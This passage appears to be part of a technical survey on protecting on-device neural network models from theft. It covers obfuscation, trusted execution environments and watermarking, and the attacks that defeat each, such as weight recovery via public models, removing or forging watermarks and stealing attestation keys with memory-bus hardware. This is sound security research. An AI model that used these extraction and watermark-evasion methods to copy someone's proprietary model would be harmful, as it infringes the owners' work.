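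DLModelExplorer's score for naming operators also fell, from 98.39% to 57.60%, but most of this drop may come from the way the score counts extra layers. For MobileNet, the published percentages fit a network of 31 original operators and 30 added ones. On that reading, DLModelExplorer named 30 of the 31 original operators correctly both with and without DynaMO, and its score halved because it mistook all 30 added operators for real ones. A copier who made the same mistake and kept every layer would also keep the constants that make the errors cancel.

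An attacker who knew about DynaMO could also learn to spot its added layers. Below the cap, an added layer's output is always the same multiple of its input, which the attacker could check from a few recorded values. DLModelExplorer, which was designed to attack ModelObfuscator, does not make this check.

### Replacing the model file with a program

*Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) removes the model file. Its tool, CustomDLCoder, reads a LiteRT model and collects the parts of LiteRT's source code that the model needs. For example, LiteRT has several versions of its convolution code for different processors and number types, and CustomDLCoder keeps only the relevant one. It fills in each layer's settings and weights and joins the pieces into a C++ program. A few settings depend on the device, so the tool tries possible values until the program matches the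 original model on 100 random inputs.

The generated programs gave exactly the same outputs as the originals in tests of eleven models, including the language model GPT-2. They were also cheaper to run, since they no longer had to load and interpret a model file:

| Average compared with LiteRT | Phone | Ubuntu workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 24.3% shorter | 21.8% shorter |
| Memory | 36.0% less | 68.8% less |

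The workstation comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers ran LiteRT through Python and the generated programs directly in C++. On the phone, the average size of the model and its engine also fell, from 94.0 to 52.2 megabytes.

Conversion tools, file readers and keyword searches all failed on the generated programs, because these tools look for a model file and there no longer is one. Zhou and colleagues did not try a decompiler or observe the programs as they ran. A generated program is much like the model executables that BTD and NeuroDeX can decompile, although neither was built for CustomDLCoder's output. An analyst could also compile LiteRT's public code and look for matching functions in the generated program. The developer can make this harder with ordinary code obfuscation, which Zhou and colleagues recommend but did not test.

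### Making accuracy depend on a secret

Hua, Li and Wang's MMGuard, a tool for Android apps, stores the wrong weights and corrects them with a key when the model runs. The developer chooses a short signature for the app. A pseudorandom generator, which always turns the same starting value into the same random-looking sequence, stretches the signature into a key as long as the weights. MMGuard subtracts this key from the weights of selected convolutions. For example, if a weight is 0.137 and the key's value is 0.9, the file contains −0.763. The app adds 0.9 back before the convolution. It also checks the model file and stops if anyone has altered it.

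Hua and colleagues show a photograph of a table and chairs, which the protected app labels correctly. The same model, copied into another app without the key, labels the photograph "purse". The paper does not report a stolen model's accuracy on a full set of test images.

Across five networks, MMGuard added an average of 449 milliseconds the first time the app used the model. ResNet-50 had the longest delay because it was the largest. Its start-up time rose from 1.39 to 2.34 seconds, but each image then took only 3% longer. Hua and colleagues modified every convolution in these tests to hide which ones they had protected, and note that modifying fewer would shorten the delay. MMGuard protected 37 of 58 real apps without help from their developers. It failed on the rest because they had unreadable files, unsupported kinds of model or unfamiliar operators.

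The signature is much smaller than the model, so it is easier to keep in secure storage or on a server. But the app must still produce the key and add it to the stored weights, and anyone who observes that step can see the original weights. Huang and colleagues point out that code which creates keys and checks files inside an app can be analysed and modified like the rest of the app.

Other researchers build the lock into the network during training. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier examples. In one, the network works properly only on hardware that contains the right key. The other uses special "passport" layers, and a forged passport makes the network's answers much worse. Neither method can protect a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Huang and colleagues describe a third method, which disguises the filters in a network's first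 layer and restores them with special circuits. With the wrong key, accuracy was between 1.0% and 9.5%. Phone developers would find this method hard to use because they do not design the chips in their customers' phones.

### Keeping a few decisive weights elsewhere

NNSplitter, developed by a different group from ModelObfuscator, works on networks that are already trained. It looks for the smallest set of weights that would ruin the network if changed, and replaces them in the file with harmful values. A trusted execution environment stores the information needed to correct them.

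The results for two small ResNets were striking:

| | ResNet-18, ten classes | ResNet-20, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 275 of 11.17 million | 96 of 0.28 million |
| Original accuracy | 93.07% | 68.28% |
| Accuracy of the file alone | 10.00% | 1.31% |
| Accuracy with the secret | 93.07% | 68.27% |

The 275 weights are about 0.002% of ResNet-18, and guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. Picking the same number of ResNet-18 weights at random reduced accuracy only to about 91%, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

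NNSplitter selects weights whose original values are almost equal. In this ResNet-18, they all lay within 0.00008 of −0.0012, so a single number can replace all 275 originals without affecting accuracy. The secret consists of 275 positions and one value, or about 1.1 kilobytes at four bytes each. The harmful values stay within the normal range for the network's weights, so they do not stand out. NNSplitter trains a second neural network to find the best filters to damage, rewarding it for choices that reduce accuracy.

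Zhou and colleagues then tried to repair the damaged networks. Limiting the size of the weights never raised accuracy to 50%. Further training on 5,000 images, a tenth of the original training set, raised the accuracy of VGG-11, another image classifier, from 10.78% to 48.75%, far below its original 92.39%. A comparison with a new network trained on the same 5,000 images would show how much the stolen weights had helped. A thief with more images would probably do better, but the researchers assume that someone with plenty of data would have little reason to steal a model.

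### Does running the model have to expose it?

Huang and colleagues raise the same objection to all forms of model obfuscation. No matter how a developer hides the weights and layers, the app has to bring them together to compute the original function, and an observer can reconstruct the model from what appears in memory.

A copier may not need to reconstruct a model protected by ModelObfuscator, DynaMO or CustomDLCoder, because these tools keep no secret outside the app. Someone could copy the rewritten model with its modified engine, or the generated program, and call it from their own app. The obfuscation would not hinder this, though an ordinary licence check might. Obfuscation does make it harder to understand the model, train it further, or calculate how to alter images to fool it.

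Neural networks are also easier to reconstruct than most programs, because they consist of simple operators from a short list. For example, ResNet-50's final layer computes each of its 1,000 scores as a weighted sum of 2,048 inputs, perhaps plus a constant. An observer who records the layer's inputs and scores for 2,049 sufficiently different images has 2,049 equations in 2,049 unknowns for each score, and can solve them for the weights. Obfuscating the layer's code doesn't prevent this if the observer can still see the layer's inputs and outputs.

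The objection is weaker if the observer cannot see part of the calculation. NNSplitter hides its corrections in a trusted execution environment, but most of the network runs in ordinary memory. The corrected results have to return there for the next layer, so an observer might still be able to use the same kind of equations.

### What theory rules out

In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can perfectly obfuscate every program. They defined obfuscation as perfect if someone who has the rewritten program can work out nothing, in a realistic amount of computing time, that they could not work out by only sending it inputs and seeing the outputs.

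The proof starts from a pair of programs. The first returns a secret number when it receives a secret password, and zero otherwise. The second tests whether another program returns that number for that password. Someone who has both programs can run the second on the first and get the answer "yes". Someone who can only send inputs to the first will almost certainly never guess a long password, so to them the first program looks like one that always returns zero. Rewriting the programs does not help, because the rewritten versions must still pass the test. The full proof combines the pair into a single program.

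This result rules out a method that can obfuscate every program, but leaves open whether one could work for neural networks such as a ResNet. The proof relies on a specially built program, and an image classifier does nothing similar. Some very simple programs can be obfuscated well. A password checker can store a scrambled form of the password from which nobody can practically recover the original.

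A weaker goal is indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size give the same outputs for every input, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated program came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this under well-studied mathematical assumptions, but known methods are far too slow for a ResNet-50.

Even a fast version would have limited value to a model's owner. It could hide which of two equivalent sets of weights the owner had trained, such as the original and rewritten numbers in the two-layer example, but a copier usually does not care because both sets give the same answers. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that this kind of obfuscation reveals no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. It may still reveal anything that all such programs have in common.

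Perfect obfuscation would not prevent imitation either, because its definition allows the copier to send inputs and see outputs, which is enough to train a substitute. ModelObfuscator accepts that its method cannot stop such attacks, but argues that they are less effective than ones that use the weights.

### When raising the cost is enough

Defenders reply that obfuscation can be worthwhile even if it can be broken. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker would need significant manual effort to understand ModelObfuscator's compiled engine. A thief who collects models from thousands of apps with a standard converter would probably move on to an easier target, and the protection adds only about 1% to running time.

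But the work of breaking one protected model can make the next one easier to break. Once DLModelExplorer existed, each further model took minutes. The random names did not protect the models, because the attack does not depend on names. Language models can now do some of the work of reading compiled code, so a 2023 estimate of manual effort is probably too high.

Whether the remaining cost deters a thief depends on the model's value. A month of an engineer's time costs about $12,000, based on Sun and colleagues' salary estimate. A month of extra work would not protect a face-recognition model that costs at least $50,000 a year to license, but it could well protect a public ResNet that a developer has lightly retrained, since a copier could retrain the same public weights for less.

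## Can secure hardware keep the weights out of reach?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep weights from a device's owner if the weights never leave the TEE and nobody breaks the hardware. But TEEs usually have little memory and no access to a graphics processor (GPU), so many designs run part of the network outside the TEE. Researchers have broken most of the designs that put private weights outside, even when the designers disguised the weights.

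### What a TEE adds to encryption

Unlike encryption at rest, a trusted execution environment (TEE) also protects the weights while the model is running, because no other software can read the TEE's memory. Most phones have Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for the operating system and apps and a secure world for a few trusted programs. Much of the research on PCs uses Intel's SGX, which lets a program set aside a protected area of memory called an enclave.

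The model's owner also has to make sure that the key reaches a real TEE. Many TEEs can produce a signed statement of which code they are running (attestation), which the owner's server can check before releasing anything. Huang and colleagues describe a phone system, Offline Model Guard, that checks the enclave before sending it the encrypted model and decrypts the model only inside the enclave.

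A TEE does not hide the model's answers, so a copier can still train a substitute on them.

### Running the whole network inside

A ResNet-50 needs about 110 megabytes to run. The weights take up 102 megabytes, and the values passing between layers add about 7 at their peak, when a block in the first stage has to keep its input for the shortcut while computing its output. SGX on older PCs has 128 megabytes of protected memory, but programs can use only about 93. The network does not fit, so the processor has to keep encrypting parts of it and moving them out of protected memory. Phone makers decide how much memory TrustZone gets, and it is often only a few tens of megabytes. With 8-bit weights and values, ResNet-50 would need about 27 megabytes, which fits in SGX and may fit in TrustZone on some phones.

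Speed is a bigger problem than memory. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), a ResNet-18 on a desktop PC processed 7.67 images per second inside SGX and 288.56 on the GPU, about 38 times as many. ResNet-18 has only 47 megabytes of weights, so the slowdown probably came mainly from running without the GPU. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports an average slowdown of 112 times for language models.

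Several systems for phones reduce one or both of these problems:

- **T-Slices** cuts the layers into pieces that fit in TrustZone's memory, loads them one after another, and keeps the rest encrypted outside. The largest layer of ResNet-50 takes up 9.4 megabytes, so even a small secure area could hold one layer at a time. However, all 102 megabytes have to pass through it for every image.
- **GuardiaNN** also keeps the model encrypted in main memory. It decrypts weights only in the secure world, reuses data in the chip's small internal memory, and leaves the decryption to dedicated hardware.
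- **ASGARD** brings the phone chip's own accelerator inside the protected area. *ASGARD* reports almost no loss of speed on existing Arm chips.
- **TZ-LLM** does something similar for language models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, wanted to avoid permanently reserving memory for the weights, but loading them afresh for each request is slow. Their system therefore starts computing while it is still loading. According to Huang and colleagues, the first word takes 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear than without protection, and later words take 1.3% to 4.9% longer.

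The last two results suggest that isolation itself costs little once the accelerator is inside the protected area.

### Keeping only some layers inside

Another approach puts part of the network in the TEE and runs the rest unprotected on the GPU. DarkneTZ estimates how much private information each layer reveals and protects the most sensitive ones. TensorShield selects individual arrays of weights to protect. Huang and colleagues report that TensorShield runs up to 25 times as fast as earlier TEE designs, after 23 to 85 minutes of measurements on the hardware.

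These designs rely on the exposed part being of little use without the hidden part. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who downloads a public pre-trained ResNet-18 and overwrites its weights with the victim model's wherever those are exposed. The attacker then trains the result on images labelled by the victim, using a set less than 1% of the size of the victim's training set.

The table shows how accurate the copies of ResNet-18 were. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 contain everyday objects and animals, and UTKFace contains faces.

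| Hidden in the TEE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 81.63% | 87.45% | 90.78% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55% | 70.11% | 86.03% | 85.65% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.94% | 78.01% | 85.05% | 84.65% |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 89.92% | 74.84% | 77.08% | 64.99% |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.61% | 79.28% | 80.83% | 76.43% |
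| Whole network | 19.88% | 15.41% | 21.66% | 45.41% |

Hiding more layers did not help much until almost all of them were hidden. Zhang and colleagues moved the boundary of the TEE step by step, starting from either end of the network. On three of the four datasets, they had to put all of ResNet-18 in the TEE to match the protection of a fully hidden network. On UTKFace, hiding about 38% of the computation was enough. An owner cannot tell in advance how much to hide, because the amount needed varies with the network and the data.

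### Sending disguised weights to the GPU

A third group of designs lets the GPU do the heavy multiplication, but with altered weights. The TEE then corrects the results. Suppose a layer has two outputs, A and B, and receives the input (2, 1). The TEE doubles A's weights, triples B's, and sends them to the GPU in swapped order:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Correct output | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = **7** | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = **4** |
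| Disguised weights | (6, 2) | (3, 6) |
| Result from the GPU | 2 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 14 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 12 |
| Correction in the TEE | 14 / 2 = **7** | 12 / 3 = **4** |

The correction takes one division per output, however many weights the output depends on. In a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels, the GPU does 576 multiplications for each division in the TEE.

ShadowNet scales and reorders convolution kernels in much this way, adds another mask, and runs the ReLUs inside the TEE. GroupCover sorts the kernels into groups and sends the GPU random blends of the kernels in each group. ConvShatter, the method in *MirageNet* (2026), breaks kernels into shared and individual parts and mixes in decoys.

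The TEE also has to hide the values it sends to the GPU, since someone who knows a layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights. It adds random numbers to the input and later subtracts their effect from the result. Calculating that effect takes as much multiplication as the layer itself, so designers compute it in advance, and some reuse the same random numbers. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that this reuse can expose all the weights.

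These exchanges between the TEE and GPU also take time. *Amulet* (2025) reduces them by multiplying each layer's weights by random matrices that cancel from one layer to the next, so the TEE handles only the network's input and final output.

### How public weights undo the disguise

Scaling a list of weights changes its length but not its direction, which is the ratio between its numbers. In the example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) both have the ratio 3 to 1. Suppose the owner started from a public model in which A's weights are (3.1, 0.9) and B's are (0.9, 2.1). An attacker who sees (6, 2) can compare its direction with each of these using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity is 0.999 for A and 0.66 for B, so (6, 2) must belong to A. Shrinking it to the length of A's public weights gives (3.06, 1.02), very close to the private (3, 1).

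*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents ArrowMatch, an attack that does this for every list of weights in a network and then corrects the lengths with a little training. The matches are much clearer in real layers, where each list has hundreds of numbers. The cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between a private list and its public ancestor averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the next closest list. ArrowMatch put at least 99.98% of the lists back in their original order.

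They attacked five methods of disguising weights, using transformers rather than ResNets. For an image transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the copies reached 86.8% to 89.9% accuracy, compared with 92.8% when all the weights were exposed and 44.1% when all were hidden. Zhang and colleagues had already used public weights to recover 95% of the weights that ShadowNet disguised, and their copy of a ShadowNet-protected ResNet-18 reached 91.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

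The attacks on hidden layers and on disguised weights both succeed because most developers start from a public model and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, since the model has to keep its general abilities, so an attacker can use the public weights to replace a hidden layer or identify a disguised one. Fine-tuning also usually changes every layer, so any exposed layer contains some of what the owner added.

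ArrowMatch uses the public weights only for comparison, and the weights it recovers include the owner's changes. A network trained from scratch has no public original to compare with, and Wang and colleagues suggest that simple disguises may be enough to protect it.

### TEESlice: train only what stays inside

Zhang and colleagues responded by deciding what to hide before training. Their system, TEESlice, keeps the weights of a public ResNet-18 unchanged. It adds small private layers, called slices, that form extra connections between the public layers, and trains only the slices on the owner's data. Each slice is about one-eighteenth the size of the layer beside it. TEESlice then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays high enough.

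The slices and the ReLUs run in the TEE, while the GPU handles the public convolutions. Everything the GPU stores is already public, so an attacker gains nothing by comparing it with the public model. Copies of the protected ResNet-18 reached 31.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.88% for copies of a fully hidden network, and 10.90% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.41%. Copies of the partly hidden networks were far more accurate on both datasets. In further tests with up to 30,000 labelled images, there was no significant difference between TEESlice and hiding everything.

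Only 3.8% to 5.3% of the computation ran inside the TEE, and the protected network processed 47 to 65 images per second. That is six to nine times as fast as running all of ResNet-18 in SGX, but about a fifth of the GPU's speed. Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy across their tests, though ResNet-18 dropped from 79.94% to 76.79% on CIFAR-100. TEESlice cannot protect a network that has already been trained in the usual way, so the owner has to train a new one.

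### ArrowCloak: hide the direction too

ArrowCloak, Wang and colleagues' defence against their own attack, works on finished networks. It scales and reorders the lists of weights and adds a different multiple of one secret list to each. In the example, the secret list could be (4, 3), the sum of A's and B's weights. Adding it once to A's doubled weights gives (10, 5), and adding it twice to B's tripled weights gives (11, 12). Neither result points in the same direction as the original weights.

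For the input (2, 1), the GPU returns 25 and 34. The TEE multiplies the input by the secret list, 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11, and removes its effect:

A = (25 − 11) / 2 = 7

B = (34 − 2 × 11) / 3 = 4

The TEE needs only one such multiplication per input, because all the outputs share the secret list. With ArrowCloak, the accuracy of the copy of the CIFAR-100 transformer fell to 55.2%, much closer to the 44.1% for a fully hidden network. Each image took 324 milliseconds, compared with 778 when everything ran in SGX and 227 for a similar system that does not disguise the weights.

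Sharing one secret list made ArrowCloak fast but also breakable. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out that everything ArrowCloak adds to a layer lies along the same direction. Across hundreds of lists, this direction becomes the strongest pattern in the disguised weights, so a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, can find it. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, removes that direction from both the disguised and the public weights, then matches the lists using the directions that remain. A layer whose lists contain 768 numbers still has 767 of them, which is easily enough.

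ArrowRevelio found at least 99.92% of the matches in six models without querying the victim model. The recovered CIFAR-100 transformer scored 90.78%, compared with 92.37% for the original. For BERT, a language model, the attack took under 12 seconds.

Wang and colleagues argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is very difficult. To show this, they needed to prove that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that Wang's team had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to look like that problem.

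ArrowCloak could use more secret lists, but each one adds work for the TEE. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT, which had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative:

| Secret lists per layer | Copy gives the same answer as the original | Correction work, compared with running these layers in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
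| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

Agreement of 48% is no better than guessing when there are two possible answers. But at that point the TEE does as much arithmetic correcting the results as it would running the protected layers itself, so there is no reason to use the GPU.

### Why the cheap disguises fail together

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that seven published schemes use only four operations. The schemes change a few individual weights, add a pattern built from a few secret lists, scale the lists, or reorder them. NNSplitter uses the first operation and corrects a few hundred harmful weights from inside a TEE. Each operation takes little computation to undo because it leaves most of the structure intact, but attackers exploit that same structure.

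Their attack, Collapse, works even on a combination of all four. Some schemes regularly change the mask on the weights so that an attacker cannot collect observations of the same one, but each change gives the attacker another view of the same private weights. Collapse compares four or more views to separate the weights from the masks, then uses the public model and a small amount of labelled data to finish the copy. It succeeded against ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO. LoRO had looked especially attractive because Xiong et al. reported that it made a model only 1.49 times slower.

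Zhou and colleagues propose two more operations, which mix the lists with one another. With these operations added, copies were on average no better than copies made from the model's answers alone. However, the team tested the new disguise only against the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to it, and ArrowCloak had also stopped the attack it was designed for. Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that disguises with security guarantees are slow because they need frequent exchanges with the TEE, while the fast ones are insecure.

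### Breaking into the TEE

Even a network that runs entirely inside a TEE depends on the hardware for its secrecy. The studies of disguised weights do not consider side-channel attacks, which use clues such as timing. These clues are likely to reveal mainly the architecture, so they threaten a company's unpublished design more than a standard ResNet.

Physical attacks are a more direct threat. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small circuit board between the processor and its memory chips. The board for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the others cost less than $1,000. SGX and similar newer technologies encrypt their memory, but the processors in these attacks always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same bytes. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without knowing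 the key. WireTap and TEE.fail used this to work out the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations.

A copier who steals an attestation key can sign a false statement that an ordinary program is running in a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE). The owner's server may then send that program the model's decryption key, so the copier doesn't have to read the model out of a TEE. The TEE.fail attack worked against current Intel and AMD server processors, and the stolen keys also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's protected GPUs.

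Intel and AMD do not promise protection against this kind of physical attack. In a data centre, guards and locked racks can keep attackers away from the hardware, but a customer who wants to copy an on-device model already has the device. Phones are harder to attack this way because their memory usually sits directly on top of the processor, so there is no socket in which to insert a circuit board. But TrustZone does not encrypt memory by itself, which is one reason GuardiaNN does.

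Attackers can also exploit bugs. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that numerous studies have found ways around the isolation of on-device models. A design that runs a whole network inside the TEE must also run the inference engine there, and perhaps a driver for the accelerator, and a bug in any of this code could expose the weights. ASGARD therefore removes code that the model does not need, and TZ-LLM keeps only a minimal part of the accelerator's driver inside the TEE.

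### Few developers can use one

Most app developers cannot simply move a model into a TEE. Phone makers decide which programs may run in TrustZone's secure world, and Apple's equivalent, the Secure Enclave, stores keys for apps but does not run their code. Intel began removing SGX from its new consumer processors in 2021. TEESlice and ArrowCloak were both timed on a desktop with an Intel processor from 2017.

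Newer hardware solves some of the performance problems, but mainly for servers. Liu and colleagues note that mature GPU protection is largely limited to NVIDIA's recent server chips, which do not help protect the copy of a model on a customer's phone.

Software support is also incomplete. Huang and colleagues point out that a protected model needs support from its file format, its inference engine, the engine's operators and every processor it runs on. No widely used system for phones provides all of this. A developer with a ResNet in LiteRT format would have to adapt the engine to each kind of TEE, get each phone maker's permission to install it, and still ship a less protected version for all other phones.

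## Can an owner prove the copying and act on it?

An owner who has both model files can usually prove that one derives from the other, unless the copier trained a new network on the original's outputs. The owner's legal options are less certain, because US and EU law generally lets people take apart a product they obtained lawfully, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

Proof is easiest when the thief ships the file unchanged, because identical files have the same hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out. Owners therefore need evidence that survives changes to the copy:

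| Evidence | When the owner must prepare it | What the owner needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight watermark: a message hidden in the weights | Before release | The model file |
| Behavioural watermark: planned wrong answers to secret inputs | Before release | Answers |
| Fingerprint: distinctive features of an unmarked model | At any time | The file or answers, depending on the method |

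### A message hidden in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) described the first weight watermark in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. They hid 256 bits in one convolution of a wide residual network, a ResNet with extra channels. The convolution had 64 kernels of 576 weights each. They averaged the kernels into one list of 576 numbers, w, which stays the same if someone reorders the kernels.

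The owner's secret key is a table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies row j by w, number by number, and adds up the products:

bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

For example, if w is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), the row (1, −2, 0.5) gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.55, so the bit is 1. The row (−1, 0.5, −0.4) gives −0.37, so the bit is 0.

To make the bits spell the chosen message, Uchida and colleagues added an embedding loss, E_R, to the network's ordinary training loss, E₀:

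E = E₀ + λE_R

E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

Here yⱼ is the sum for bit j after a sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and λ (0.01 in their tests) sets how much the message counts. If the bit should be 1 and the sum is 0.55, the loss for that bit is 0.46. Raising the sum to 3 cuts the loss to 0.05, so training nudges the weights to raise the sum.

The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images, against 8.04% for an unmarked one. All 256 bits of the message survived further training and setting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero. When 80% were set to zero, only two bits were wrong. Adding the message after training worked much less well, because the error rate had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit was right.

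### How to remove the message, or fake one

A thief can try to overwrite the watermark's message with another. When Uchida and colleagues did this, 30.9% of the bits changed in the layer with 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4% in a layer with 2,304. Even with 30.9% changed, about 177 of the 256 bits were still correct. Random guessing would get about 128 right, and would reach 177 less than once in a hundred million tries. But *RIGA* (2019) reports that Wang and Kerschbaum could easily detect the watermark and remove it by overwriting.

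Reordering channels takes less work and doesn't damage the network. Uchida's method averages over a layer's kernels, so their order doesn't affect the watermark, but the order of the layer's input channels does. A thief can change that order by reordering the previous layer's output channels. *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026) tested a similar weight watermark on an image-generating network. After reordering, only 55% of the bits were correct, and none of 20 attempts recovered the message.

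*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead adds dummy neurons, whose effects cancel out. An attacker might also split one neuron into two that together have the same effect as the original. This changes the length of w, so the key no longer fits. Adding less than 5% more neurons raised the error rate in Uchida's message above 50%, while the network's accuracy stayed at 91.55%. The attack defeated nine published watermarks, though one of them would have resisted it better if its software had handled the changed layer sizes.

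Yan and colleagues could remove the dummy neurons, but the message was still unreadable because the attack had also rescaled the weights. They could restore the message only by comparing the copy with the original. An owner who can restore it this way has already shown that the weights match. The message may still help trace a leak if each customer received a different one.

Someone can also fake a watermark in a model they did not make. They pick any message, draw a random row for each bit, and reverse the signs of every row that gives the wrong bit. With the resulting key, they can read the message perfectly from the untouched weights. A watermark is therefore convincing only if the owner can show that the key existed before the dispute, for example by depositing it with a third party before releasing the model.

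### Marking a model that is already in an app

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets an app store add behavioural watermarks to the models in developers' apps. The tool extracts a LiteRT model, uses the public file format to build an editable version, changes the final layer, and repackages the app. In one example, a watermarked banknote recogniser reads a 20-euro note as a 5-euro note when the picture contains a secret pattern.

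LiteRT cannot train its ordinary model files, so THEMIS calculates the new weights directly. It runs the trigger images through the network and records the inputs to the final layer, T. The layer's scores are TW + b, where W is its weights and b its constants. In each image's scores, THEMIS swaps the value for the correct class with the value for the planned wrong one, giving S′. It then solves for weights that produce these scores:

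W′ = T⁺(S′ − b)

T⁺ is the pseudoinverse of T, which gives the best available fit when no exact solution exists.

The new weights also affect ordinary images, and the damage depends on how much suitable data the store has. The team tested three network designs on four datasets:

| Images available | Trigger images that gave the planned answer | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 92.6–98.8% | 0.1–0.9 |
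| A tenth of it | 86.6–95.0% | 1.9–6.7 |
| None, so THEMIS made its own | 80.1–89.6% | 3.5–12.8 |

Few developers would accept a loss of twelve points. A store is most likely to lack data for specialised models, such as medical ones.

THEMIS marked 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, or 81%. Marking counted as successful if the app still ran and the trigger worked, so the figure does not measure how accurate the apps' models remained. The failures came from apps that resisted repackaging and from encrypted models that the tool could not extract. THEMIS extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted models, while the earlier tool by Sun and colleagues extracted seven.

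The watermark survived three attacks that trained a new network on the marked model's answers. Huang and colleagues did not test further training of the copied model, reasoning that on-device models cannot be trained. But REOM can make most LiteRT models trainable. A thief who then replaced the last layer to recognise new classes would delete the watermark, which is entirely in that layer. Uchida and colleagues had put their watermark in convolutional layers partly to avoid this problem.

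A THEMIS watermark would show that a model came from a particular app, but not that the app's developer made it. If two developers ship the same free ResNet, neither gains a claim to the model by watermarking their copy.

### Recognising an unmarked model by its mistakes

An owner can fingerprint a classifier by the places where it switches from one answer to another, because these differ even between networks trained on the same images. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) start with images that the owner's network classifies confidently. For each image, they find the smallest change that alters the answer, then enlarge that change by a factor τ. The owner shows the altered images to the suspect model and counts how often its answers match those of the owner's network.

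If τ is too small, slight retraining will undo the effect. If it is too large, unrelated networks will make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues derive limits on both sides:

1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

‖δ‖ is the size of the change, ε is how far a thief's modifications might shift the scores, and c is how steeply the owner's scores change at the switching point. For independent networks, m is their lead for the correct answer and L is how quickly their scores can change. With ‖δ‖ = 0.5, ε = 0.5, c = 4, m = 6 and L = 2, τ must be between 1.5 and 3. The method picks the midpoint, 2.25, to leave the most room on both sides. In practice the owner must estimate these quantities from a few sample networks, so the limits are not guarantees.

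They tested the method on a ResNet-18 with 120 modified copies and 120 independent networks. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen copy matches more of the fingerprint than a randomly chosen independent network, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the copy | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing small weights | 1.000 |
| Further training | 0.979 |
| Training a new network on the copy's answers | 0.756 |
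| Removing weights, then training a new network | 0.689 |

At 0.756, an independent network would match better than a real copy about a quarter of the time. That might justify a closer look at a suspect model, but not an accusation.

Other behavioural tests can lead an owner to accuse an innocent developer. Dataset inference checks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. *Holmes* (2025) applied it to a ResNet-18 and two VGG16 networks, each fine-tuned on different data. The test wrongly flagged the ResNet-18 as stolen from one VGG16, and both VGG16s as stolen from the ResNet-18.

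### Comparing two weight files

Two networks that start from different random weights arrange their units in unrelated orders, while fine-tuning leaves each unit where it was. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then check whether the matched units appear in the same order in both models. Independent networks would almost never share an order.

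The result is a p-value, the probability of a match this close if the models had independent starting weights. It is valid even if both models learned from the same data. Among 21 language models, the test found all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text). It also linked a leaked model from Mistral to Meta's Llama 2.

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that pairs the units twice, using two different calculations that each unit performs. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. The second test does not give exact p-values, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. On related pairs, the results were almost zero.

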